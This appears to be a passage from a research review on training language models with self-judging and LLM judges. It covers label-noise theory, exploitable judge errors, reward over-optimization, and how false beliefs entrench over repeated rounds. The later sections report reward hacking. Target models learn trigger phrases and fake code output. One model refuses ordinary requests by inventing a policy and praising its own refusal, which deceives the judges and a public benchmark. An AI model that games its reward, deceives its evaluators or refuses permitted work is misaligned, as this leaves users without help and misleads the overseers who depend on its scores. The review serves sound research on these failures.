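The measurements broadly fit this. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, which the fifteen models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average, judging accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own problem-solving ability. On hard ones, solved 10% to 30% of the time, accuracy leveled off at around 65% even for the better judges, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard logical reasoning problems, judges did worse than guessing, which would happen if most of them had accepted the same wrong answer.

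Zhou and colleagues also found that filtering helped weak and middling models most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points without filtering and by 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. For the strongest models, filtering added at most about 10 points at any level of difficulty, and replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o made little difference.

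These gains come from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B judging a range of models, so they are only indirect evidence of how much a model gains from judging itself. A self-judge starts out only as capable as the model it judges, which is less favorable than GPT-4o judging a 9-billion-parameter model. Self-judging probably works best where the model's mistakes are scattered and its answers contain something to check, as in arithmetic or code.

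Factual claims are the least promising case for self-judging. The judge can't recalculate the origin of the name "Wyoming". It can only recall it again, from the same weights that produced the claim. If the target gives a different invented origin each time, the judge may catch the error because its own answer doesn't match. But it will agree every time if the target consistently gives the same false answer, such as a Dakota origin.

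## How much labelling error can training tolerate?

Training can tolerate many errors from a judge if they are random. In theory, the target model improves as long as the judge accepts good responses more often than flawed ones. In some experiments, wrong labels on 20% to 40% of the data lowered the model's score by only a few points. But repeated errors do more damage than random ones at the same rate, and a self-judge probably repeats many of its errors. Nearly all the evidence comes from accept-or-reject rewards on math and code, so it applies only partly to training on written judgments.

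### How random errors weaken the signal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to GRPO, the method that compares each response's reward with the average for its group. Take a single prompt and let

- *p* be the share of the target's responses that are good,
- *a* be the share of good responses that the judge accepts,
- *b* be the share of flawed responses that the judge accepts.

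An accepted response earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The Youden index is *J* = *a* − *b*.

1. Good responses earn *a* on average and flawed ones earn *b*. The average over all responses is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which equals *b* + *pJ*.
2. GRPO subtracts that average. This leaves a good response with (1 − *p*)*J* and a flawed one with −*pJ*.
3. The gap between the two is *J*. With a perfect judge it would be 1.

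Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by *J*. General leniency has no effect of its own, because it raises the average reward as much as it raises each individual reward. In the beef problem with one right answer out of four, correct rewards gave a signal of +0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. A judge that accepts 90% of good responses and 60% of flawed ones has a *J* of 0.3, which shrinks the signals to +0.225 and −0.075 on average.

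GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the average reward. If the model can only give one kind of good response and one kind of flawed response, the share of good responses changes at a rate proportional to

(*J* / σ) · [*p*(1 − *p*)]²

Everything here except *J* is positive, so the model improves when *J* is above zero, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it is below zero.

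Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate": when *J* is above zero, the judge's errors slow training but don't change where the model ends up. They estimate that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. Their formula gives that result for a judge that rejects 25% of good responses and accepts 25% of bad ones, when half the responses are good. When 90% are good, the same judge makes learning about three times slower.

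The result depends on several assumptions:

- The judge errs at one fixed rate on good responses and another on flawed ones, whatever the responses look like. If the model can learn to trigger a false acceptance, *J* no longer predicts the outcome, as *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found.
- The model sometimes gets the prompt right. If it never does, there is nothing to reinforce.
- Groups are large, training steps are small, and the responses come from the current version of the model.
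- Nothing holds the model near its starting point. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from it (a KL penalty), and the model then settles where the penalty balances the signal. A lower *J* leaves it closer to the start, so errors do change the final result.

The formula also applies to each prompt separately. A judge with a *J* of 0.6 on four-fifths of prompts and −0.2 on the rest has an average *J* of 0.44. That average is well above zero, but training will make the model worse on the fifth of prompts where *J* is negative. As the table of recurring mistakes in the previous section showed, *J* can fall below zero on prompts where the model usually makes the same mistake.

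### Accuracy can rank judges in the wrong order

Suppose three judges each evaluate 1,000 responses, of which 713 are good, as in the first round with GPT-4:

| | Always approves | Accepts 90% of good, 60% of flawed | Accepts 60% of good, 5% of flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.3% | 75.7% | 70.0% |
| Youden index | 0 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Responses it faults | 0 | 186 | 558 |
| Good responses among those | 0 | 71 | 285 |
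| Flawed responses it passes | 287 | 172 | 14 |
| Share of accepted responses that are good | 71.3% | 78.8% | 96.8% |

The third judge has by far the highest *J*, even though it is the least accurate. The first judge is more accurate, but a model trained with GRPO on its judgments would learn nothing.

To measure *J*, a developer needs to check enough flawed responses, which are scarcer than sound ones. For the second judge, 1,000 checked responses give a *J* of 0.30 with a 95% interval of about ±0.06. With 100 checked responses, only about 29 of them flawed, the interval widens to ±0.19. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring *J* on the target's own responses at the start and end of training, and reporting it with such an interval.

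### Testing the threshold at zero

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming problems, where running a program against tests shows whether it is correct. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first try. The results are averages over five runs of 1,410 steps:

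| *J* | Good programs rejected | Flawed programs accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The threshold matches the theory's prediction. The gains are also roughly proportional to *J*, with a *J* of 0.7 producing 73% of the gain from perfect verdicts. But the runs were too short to show whether the noisier ones would eventually have caught up, so they support the claim that labelling errors slow training better than the claim that errors don't change its final result.

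The collapse at −0.1 is much more severe than a weak negative signal would suggest. Rad and colleagues think it may be partly due to responses that grew too long. The software gave zero reward to any response it cut off, which would have added false rejections and lowered *J* further.

At a *J* of 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues say this fits their long-run learning rates, but those rates predict the opposite. The formula itself explains the result better. When fewer than half of the responses are good, σ is smaller for a judge that makes only false rejections than for one with the same *J* that makes only false acceptances. The signal is then stronger, so false rejections do less harm. The reverse is true when more than half are good. About 13% of Qwen2.5-3B's responses were good at the start, well inside the range where false acceptances are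 worse.

This could also explain an apparently conflicting result. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false rejections did more damage than false acceptances on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Recent models solve most of those problems. Most responses from a target model like LLaMA2-chat-13b are also good (713 in 1,000), so false rejections should slow its training more than false acceptances.

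### Preference labels, and why the harm comes late

Random errors weaken preference labels in a similar way. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, the better response wins 1 − *e* of the comparisons and loses *e*, so the net signal is 1 − 2*e*. When 40% of the labels are wrong, the net signal is 0.2.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early systematic test, reported in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO to summarize posts and hold conversations, using labels from a larger reward model and corrupting a chosen share of them. When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against the untrained model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model won more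 than half of its comparisons when 45% of the labels were wrong, but less than half when 50% were wrong.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, give a theoretical reason for this shape. With enough data, and if the two kinds of example are easy to tell apart, the trained model's error stays near zero until nearly half the labels are wrong. The safe limit is one half minus a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log *N* / *N*) for *N* examples.

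Suppose 101 comparisons bear on the same lesson, such as keeping summaries short, and the model learns whatever the majority of labels supports. If each label independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority is almost certain to be right. At a 40% error rate, the majority is right 98% of the time, and at 45%, 84%. With only 11 comparisons, a 40% error rate lowers the figure to 75%. A few thousand judgments may therefore teach common lessons reliably and rare ones badly, even if the error rate is the same for both.

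### The same error rate, different damage

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show how much depends on where the errors fall. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, sampling 16 programs per problem. In the main experiment, they reversed every test result for a whole group of 16 with some probability, and drew again each time the problem came up. The score is the average share of tests passed, with a deduction for responses that contain no code block:

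| Groups reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in training | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.880 | 0.817 | 0.599 |

The untrained model scored 0.487. Labelling error of up to 20% lowered the score by less than a point, but the true loss could be two or three points because each setting had three to six runs and there were only 90 validation problems.

Reversing a whole group is a mild error, though. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of individual programs instead, the best score was 0.864, and flipping individual tests at the same rate gave 0.854. The expected reward is the same in all these cases, but individual errors also disturb groups that should give no training signal. If all 16 programs are correct, reversing the whole group still leaves them with equal rewards and no signal. But if an accept-or-reject judge wrongly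 rejects one of them, GRPO gives that program a signal of −3.87 and the others +0.26 each. Such mistakes cancel out over many groups, but they make each training step noisier. A self-judge that evaluates responses one at a time will make this kind of error.

Plesner and colleagues also trained the model with 25 combinations of the two error rates, from 5% to 50% each. These are some of the best scores:

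| | 5% false acceptances | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false rejections | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

The scores barely change until both error rates are high. But each setting had only one run, except for two runs with both rates at 50%, so differences of a point or two mean little. With both rates at 50%, *J* is zero, yet the model still reached 0.781. The deduction for missing code blocks stayed correct throughout, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish a response in the right format.

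Gupta and Joshi cite this work's advice to put precision first, which means avoiding false acceptances. The grid can't support that advice, because each error applied to a whole group of programs at once. A false acceptance gave every program in the group full marks, and a false rejection gave every program none. Either way, all the programs in the group get the same score, so swapping the two error rates doesn't change what the model learns from correctness.

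The most relevant experiment for a self-judge replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the target reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it stalled at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the passing results, but the small one was less precise. Each judge was used in only one run, and the two differed in more than their error rates. Still, the loss of 20 points is far larger than the loss caused by random reversals of up to 30% of groups.

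### Why noise looks harmless in some studies and destructive in others

Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%. With correct rewards it reached 75.85%, so the errors lowered the final score by about 4 points. The steep rise from 4.82% suggests that training mostly brought out ability the model already had, which may not require very accurate labels.

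Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the labels were reversed on only 30% of questions. *J* is 0.4 there, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. Tolerance measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to another. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use a Qwen model.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that earlier claims of robustness rest partly on bad data. One study had trained on answer keys that were supposed to be 100% wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of them were correct. They removed the correct ones and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. Average accuracy was 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong keys than with clean data, and 9.8 points lower with 100% wrong keys. Training methods designed to cope with noise did no better than plain GRPO.

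These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because the studies used different kinds of errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up. With 20% of groups reversed, a problem that comes up ten times gets the right signal about eight times, so the correct signals outweigh the errors. Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys were the same on every pass and came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes. The model was therefore already inclined to give the answers they rewarded, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys. After training, it was less likely than the untrained model to find a right answer in several attempts.

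A self-judge's errors resemble those wrong keys more than random errors, because it tends to share the target's false beliefs. The slow, steady losses that Zhu and Kang reported are therefore the better guide to how much these shared beliefs harm training. Even so, the loss was only 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong.

Training settings explain some of the remaining disagreement. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, used a KL penalty and omitted clipping, which usually limits how far one update can change the model. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

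Arunkumar and colleagues saw a more extreme case. Their 4-billion-parameter model explained access decisions by citing which of ten features had mattered, and a program computed the true score exactly. The model started at 0.731, and training on error-free scores raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. When the grader misread each feature with a probability of 5%, the model reached 0.821. At 15%, it fell to 0.678, below its starting point, and to 0.083 without clipping. With ten features, a 15% error rate per feature means that about 80% of the scores include at least one misreading. Errors would compound in the same way for a judge that checks a response against a long list of criteria.

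Some apparent tolerance of labelling error comes from gains that don't depend on learning from the labels. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on newer problems. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems, since it could complete 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of each.

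A positive *J* seems to be necessary for learning from the labels, but it is not enough when the errors aren't random. Many real judges have a positive *J*. The error rates in the survey give 0.50 for one language model judging MATH-500 answers and 0.83 for a weak judge applying medical criteria. But in another study in the survey, judges with 81% accuracy or less made the model worse than it was before training, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it.

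### From rewards to written judgments

The simplest way to use a self-judge is to keep the responses it accepts and train the target to imitate them. This filtering also helps only when *J* is above zero. For example, filtering with the second judge in the table of 1,000 responses raises the share of good responses from 71.3% to 78.8%.

CUT also learns from critiques of faulted responses, but its signals don't add up to zero within each group as GRPO's do. An invented fault in a confident correct answer can push the model much harder than false praise does. The share of critiques that fault good responses may therefore matter more than *J*, which gives equal weight to the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate. This share is 38% (71 of 186) for the second judge in the table and 51% (285 of 558) for the third, so CUT might do better with the second, even though the third has the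 higher *J*.

*J* also doesn't measure whether a critique identifies the right words as the flaw. If half of the second judge's 115 critiques of flawed responses identify the wrong words, only about 57 of its 186 critiques train the model as intended, but its *J* is still 0.3.

Xu and colleagues' results do not give a reliable estimate of their self-judge's *J*. The self-judge achieved about half of GPT-4's gain, which would suggest a *J* near 0.5 if the gain were roughly proportional to *J*, as it was in Rad and colleagues' runs. But the one-half figure is very uncertain, and CUT may not follow the same proportion.

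None of these experiments put errors into written critiques, so they leave open how much error CUT tolerates. Using the judgments that Xu and colleagues released, a team could replace 10%, 20% and 40% of GPT-4's critiques with praise, invent faults in the same percentages of good responses, and train a separate target model on each version. It could also create a set in which every verdict is correct but the criticism is moved to the wrong sentence, to measure the damage from errors that *J* doesn't capture.

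## Why can a judge that scores well in tests still train a worse model?

A test measures a judge on a fixed set of responses. During training, the target model's responses keep shifting toward whatever the judge rewards. Suppose a judge overrates one unusual kind of flawed response. If the test contains few responses of that kind, the judge will still score well, but the target model can learn to write them every time.

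### Errors that the target can learn to trigger

An error is random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is good. The target can't make random errors more frequent, so the judge's error rates stay the same throughout training. A systematic error depends on some other property of the prompt or response, such as a particular word in the response. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false acceptance exploitable when the target can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

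Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random and systematic errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a program that checked the answers correctly except for one error they had built in. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, which got 20.6% of the sums right before training:

| Error built into the checker | Sums right after training |
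|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

The word "python" was so damaging because the model learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output, instead of doing the arithmetic. With "Certainly", the model mostly opened with that word and then worked through the sum as usual. This second model stopped improving because almost every response now earned the full reward, which left it nothing to learn from.

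Egashira and colleagues used two quantities to predict the damage. One is how often the trigger appears before training. The other is its "conditional advantage", the average signal that GRPO would give responses containing the trigger if the verdicts were correct. It is negative when those responses are worse than average. Phrases that were common and had a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses at the start, and rewarding it produced a model that repeated the prompt and got about 2% of its sums right. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. The model trained with that trigger never adopted it and got 89% of its sums right.

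The harm also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the checker accepted "python" responses 80% of the time, Qwen3-1.7B began to collapse but then partly recovered. At 50%, the model didn't exploit the error and learned almost as well as with correct verdicts. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be the whole reason, because the measure uses correct verdicts and doesn't depend on how often the trigger works. A more likely explanation is that invented output earned 0.5 on average, less than the model could earn by learning to add.

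Neither the checker's error rate nor its Youden index before training predicts the results of training well. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and training stalled at a mediocre level. When they allowed errors on only one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models were worse, probably because they learned to aim too high or too low.

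Systematic false rejections did much less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums.

Real judges can have such errors without anyone deliberately introducing them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:" because the judge tended to approve responses that opened that way. In another study, five of ten runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted.

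### Over-optimization

Researchers knew about this problem before they used language models as judges. Gao and colleagues trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, then optimized a language model against the small ones, either with reinforcement learning or by sampling *n* responses and keeping the one with the highest score. The larger model's score, which they treated as the true score, rose at first and then fell while the small model's score kept rising, a pattern they called over-optimization.

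Their formulas for the true score use *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's responses have moved from those of the original model:

- Best of *n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects how much the true score rises at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-*n* score peaks at *d* = 2.5 and returns to zero at *d* = 5. Larger reward models generally reached higher true scores. A larger target model gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same distance.

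Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the small reward model's score were the true score plus well-behaved independent noise. Some of the optimization would be wasted on selecting answers whose scores the noise happened to raise, so the true score would rise more slowly than the measured one, but it would never fall. The fall they observed therefore suggests that the reward model makes errors of another kind.

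More labels help surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Beyond *K* ≈ log *M*, further optimization risks doing harm. The natural logarithm of 3,000 is 8.0 and that of 5,000 is 8.5, so on this theory 2,000 extra labels would barely change how hard a developer can safely optimize. The predicted dependence on *M* fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons well, but those experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training one, and the labels were preferences rather than critiques.

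### Two judges with nearly the same test score

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with language models as judges. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers. It scored responses from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples. Liu and colleagues used these to fine-tune Qwen3 models as two kinds of judge:

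- Score-only judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score immediately.
- Reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning as well as its score. They then went through reinforcement learning, which mainly cured them of badly formatted output.

Liu and colleagues used these judges to train three target models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge, which was not used to train the targets, scored their responses to 1,000 held-out instructions during the runs.

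Every score-only judge led to reward hacking, in which the target learned to get higher scores from the judge without doing the task better. Most targets ended up with the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while gpt-oss-120b scored them lower and lower. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and started falling later. Liu and colleagues tried a KL penalty at four strengths with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and none of them prevented the hacking.

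The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge gave the opposite result, with targets that gpt-oss-120b rated very highly. Yet the usual test would have favored the larger judge. On 738 held-out examples, the 14-billion-parameter score-only judge had an agreement of 87.82 with the reference judge, and the small reasoning judge had 85.94. (The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.)

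### What the highly rated models had learned

The reference judge's ratings rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had learned to deceive. It refused ordinary requests, such as one for an essay about good habits, claiming that a policy forbade them. It then made up that policy and added a note praising its refusal. In the example they print, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal a 9.

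The judge's instructions already included a warning about responses written to win a high score. Liu and colleagues tried several more specific warnings, but the reference judge still gave such responses high scores.

The deception also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard technical prompts. Another Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's much stronger o3 on both. The two Qwen targets scored much lower, so not every model learns such an effective deception. Judges newer than GPT-4.1 may also be harder to fool.

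So the reasoning judge did not train a better model for users than the score-only judge did, but anyone looking only at the scores would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem. The same doubt applies to Xu and colleagues' AlpacaEval results, although they found no such deception and trained far less.

### Which parts of the reasoning judge mattered

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why some of them satisfied the reference judge. Sorted by agreement, their results show how little the test revealed:

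| Judge | Agreement | Targets as rated by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.34 | Very high |
| 14B, score only | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning | 85.99 | In between |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.94 | Very high |
| 4B, reasoning, not trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
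| 8B, short reasoning | 79.88 | More severe hacking than with medium-length reasoning |

Distillation, which here means imitating the reference judge's reasoning, was essential. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone agreed with the reference judge almost as often as distilled judges did at 4 billion parameters, but their targets hacked them. Rubrics, which are lists of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each instruction, improved the score-only judge's agreement but didn't stop the hacking. Longer reasoning helped, as the three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning before scoring, and their targets' ratings improved in that order. The judge's size also mattered, since targets trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge eventually got worse.

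One explanation for the effect of distillation is that a judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b also learns to make the same mistakes. A target trained to fool the small judge would then fool the large one too. Score-only judges have different weaknesses, so the reference judge can detect responses that exploit them. Liu and colleagues interpret the result more favorably, as a sign that detailed supervision of the reasoning process makes a better judge. Both could be true, but the deceptive responses fit the first explanation well. If the first explanation is right, a self-judge that imitates GPT-4's critiques may pass on some of GPT-4's weaknesses, and GPT-4 would be poorly suited to detecting them.

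### What test scores can predict

*RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that a reward model needs a high benchmark score to train a model well, but that a high score isn't enough. The score was a better predictor of how well a reward model would pick the best of several responses, a task that doesn't change the model that wrote them.

The choice of test prompts also matters. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with how much a reward model improved its target. Accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted this improvement considerably better.

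A judge that does much better in tests may train a model that is only a little better. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that decide whether a response meets a criterion. One was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts. The other was a small classifier that read the verdict from the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. On science questions, the small judge scored 0.835 on a measure of accuracy (macro-F1) and the large one scored 0.609. Training with the small judge raised the trained model's score from 0.232 to 0.643, and training with the large one raised it to 0.594.

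### Is one round on 1,000 labels exposed to this?

Xu and colleagues' self-judge labeled 1,000 responses once, whereas Liu and colleagues' judges scored at least 1.2 million in a full run. The smaller number gives less protection than it seems to, because the share of wrong answers a judge accepts can rise within about that many labels. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school math problems with a fixed judge that saw no reference answers. In one pairing, the judge and the model being trained were both versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is close to self-judging. The judge accepted 56% of that model's wrong answers at the start, about 69% after roughly 1,100 responses (about 17 steps of 64 responses each), and 98% by the end of training.

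Wang's models could get wrong answers accepted through ordinary mistakes. One of them counted 5, 8 and 28 pictures correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter target's accuracy stayed at 61% when it trained with that judge, but fell to 43% with the judge of its own size after 150 steps, or 9,600 responses. Most of the drop came late, and at step 40 accuracy was still slightly above where it had started. The target therefore began exploiting the judge within about 1,000 responses, before it became measurably worse at math.

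Wang's targets also had an advantage over a target in Xu and colleagues' loop. Reinforcement learning updates the model after every step and then judges its new responses, so a response that happens to score well quickly becomes more common. In Xu and colleagues' loop, all 1,000 responses come from the original target, and the self-judge never evaluates what the target writes afterward. Suppose the self-judge wrongly favors a kind of response that the target writes once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that one appears among the 1,000 is about 10%, and if one does, the target trains on a single example of it. But if the self-judge regularly passes mistakes that the original target often makes, one round is enough to reinforce them.

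*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes training in fewer than ten rounds, each on responses scored in advance, as much less likely to cause reward hacking than judging new responses continuously during training.

Over-optimization can also happen when the labels are fixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and two similar methods, which train directly on fixed preferences, even with a single pass through the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments by Tang and colleagues in which methods that used only fixed data deteriorated more than those that sampled new responses. The paper suggests that fixed data don't constrain the model properly. Although a model trained on fixed labels can't search for the judge's weaknesses, it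 can drift into kinds of response that no label covers, and nothing in the data then corrects it.

None of these experiments used CUT or written critiques. The best evidence about Xu and colleagues' own round is that the target's score also rose on TruthfulQA, which is scored without a judge, so serious reward hacking after one round seems unlikely. Repeating the loop would increase the risk, because from the second round on, the self-judge would be labeling responses shaped in part by its own earlier judgments.

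## Do false claims build up when a model keeps learning from its own judge?

False claims probably build up where the model already gets a fact consistently wrong. Repeated rounds of training can entrench these errors even while the model's average score improves. Most of the evidence comes from other ways of training a model on its own output, and few studies report factual accuracy after every round.

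Xu and colleagues warn in their limitations that hallucinations may accumulate as a model keeps interacting with its self-judge, because the judge's mistakes can make CUT mislabel words. They didn't test this. Their self-judge labeled responses for only one round, and GPT-4 was the judge in their five-round experiment.

### How a false claim spreads

Three things can go wrong from one round to the next:

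- The judge accepts a false claim, and the target learns to repeat it.
- The judge faults a true claim, and the target learns to avoid it.
- The developer retrains the judge on labels it produced itself, so its mistakes become part of its standard.

A frozen judge can't drift in this last way, but it tends to make the same mistakes about the same claims in every round.

The best evidence concerns false claims in responses that training rewards. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models with GRPO to answer trivia questions and questions about stories and articles. The reward depended only on the final answer, but the reasoning before it often contained false statements. Atmakuru and Goyal turned false statements from rewarded responses into multiple-choice questions, each with one false statement among its four options.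 After training rewarded a response, the models picked its false statement 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set.

After a second pass through the data, the models still picked the early false statements about as often, and a KL penalty reduced the effect only slightly. When "None of the above" was an option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often than before. Retracting a false claim didn't prevent training from reinforcing it. If a model wrote that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrected itself and then answered correctly, training reinforced the false claim about as strongly as an uncorrected one.

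In these experiments, the verdicts on the final answers were correct. A self-judge could therefore reinforce false claims even if it never accepted a wrong answer, because a response that is good overall can still contain a false detail. Any wrong answers it did accept would add to those false claims. The effect is modest, though, and Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that picks a false statement from a list won't necessarily write it in an ordinary answer.

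The effect was strongest on questions that the models rarely got right, and GRPO's arithmetic may explain why. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it gets a signal of +2.65. If seven are correct, each gets +0.38. GRPO therefore reinforces a false statement in a lone correct answer about seven times as strongly as one in a group with seven correct answers.

Training can also make false claims harder for a self-judge to catch. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained models with their aligned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. Each pretrained model gave 38 to 104 wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, while each aligned version gave 560 to 2,061. Confident correct answers also increased, but only by a factor of about two to four. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question that an aligned model had confidently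 got wrong, 68.4% of the errors were stable, meaning that the model repeated the same false answer.

A self-judge is least likely to catch stable errors, because it tends to repeat them. The models in this comparison had gone through their developers' usual alignment training, without a self-judge, so many of their errors would already be stable before the first self-judged round.

### A rising average can hide hardening beliefs

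Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on 90% of questions, so its Youden index *J*, the difference between the two rates, is 0.5. On the other 10%, the target has learned a false claim and gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The judge has learned the same claim, so it accepts 60% of wrong answers and only 40% of correct ones, and *J* is −0.2. Its average *J* across all questions is 0.43, which looks good.

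In each round, the target answers every question many times, the judge filters the answers, and the target learns to answer in the same proportions as the accepted set. This multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. That ratio is 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, on the ordinary questions and 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, on the false beliefs. The table shows the share of correct answers. In the last column, the judge changes with the target and accepts an answer if it matches the target's latest attempt.

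| | Ordinary questions | False beliefs, frozen judge | Average, frozen judge | False beliefs, changing judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 40% | 67% | 40% |
| After round 1 | 86% | 31% | 81% | 31% |
| After round 2 | 94% | 23% | 87% | 16% |
| After round 3 | 98% | 16% | 90% | 4% |

A developer who watches the average sees it rise from 67% to 90%, while the target's false answers rise from 60% to 84% with the frozen judge and to 96% with the changing one. The changing judge's approval rate on these questions rises from 52% to 93%, so its scores also look like improvement.

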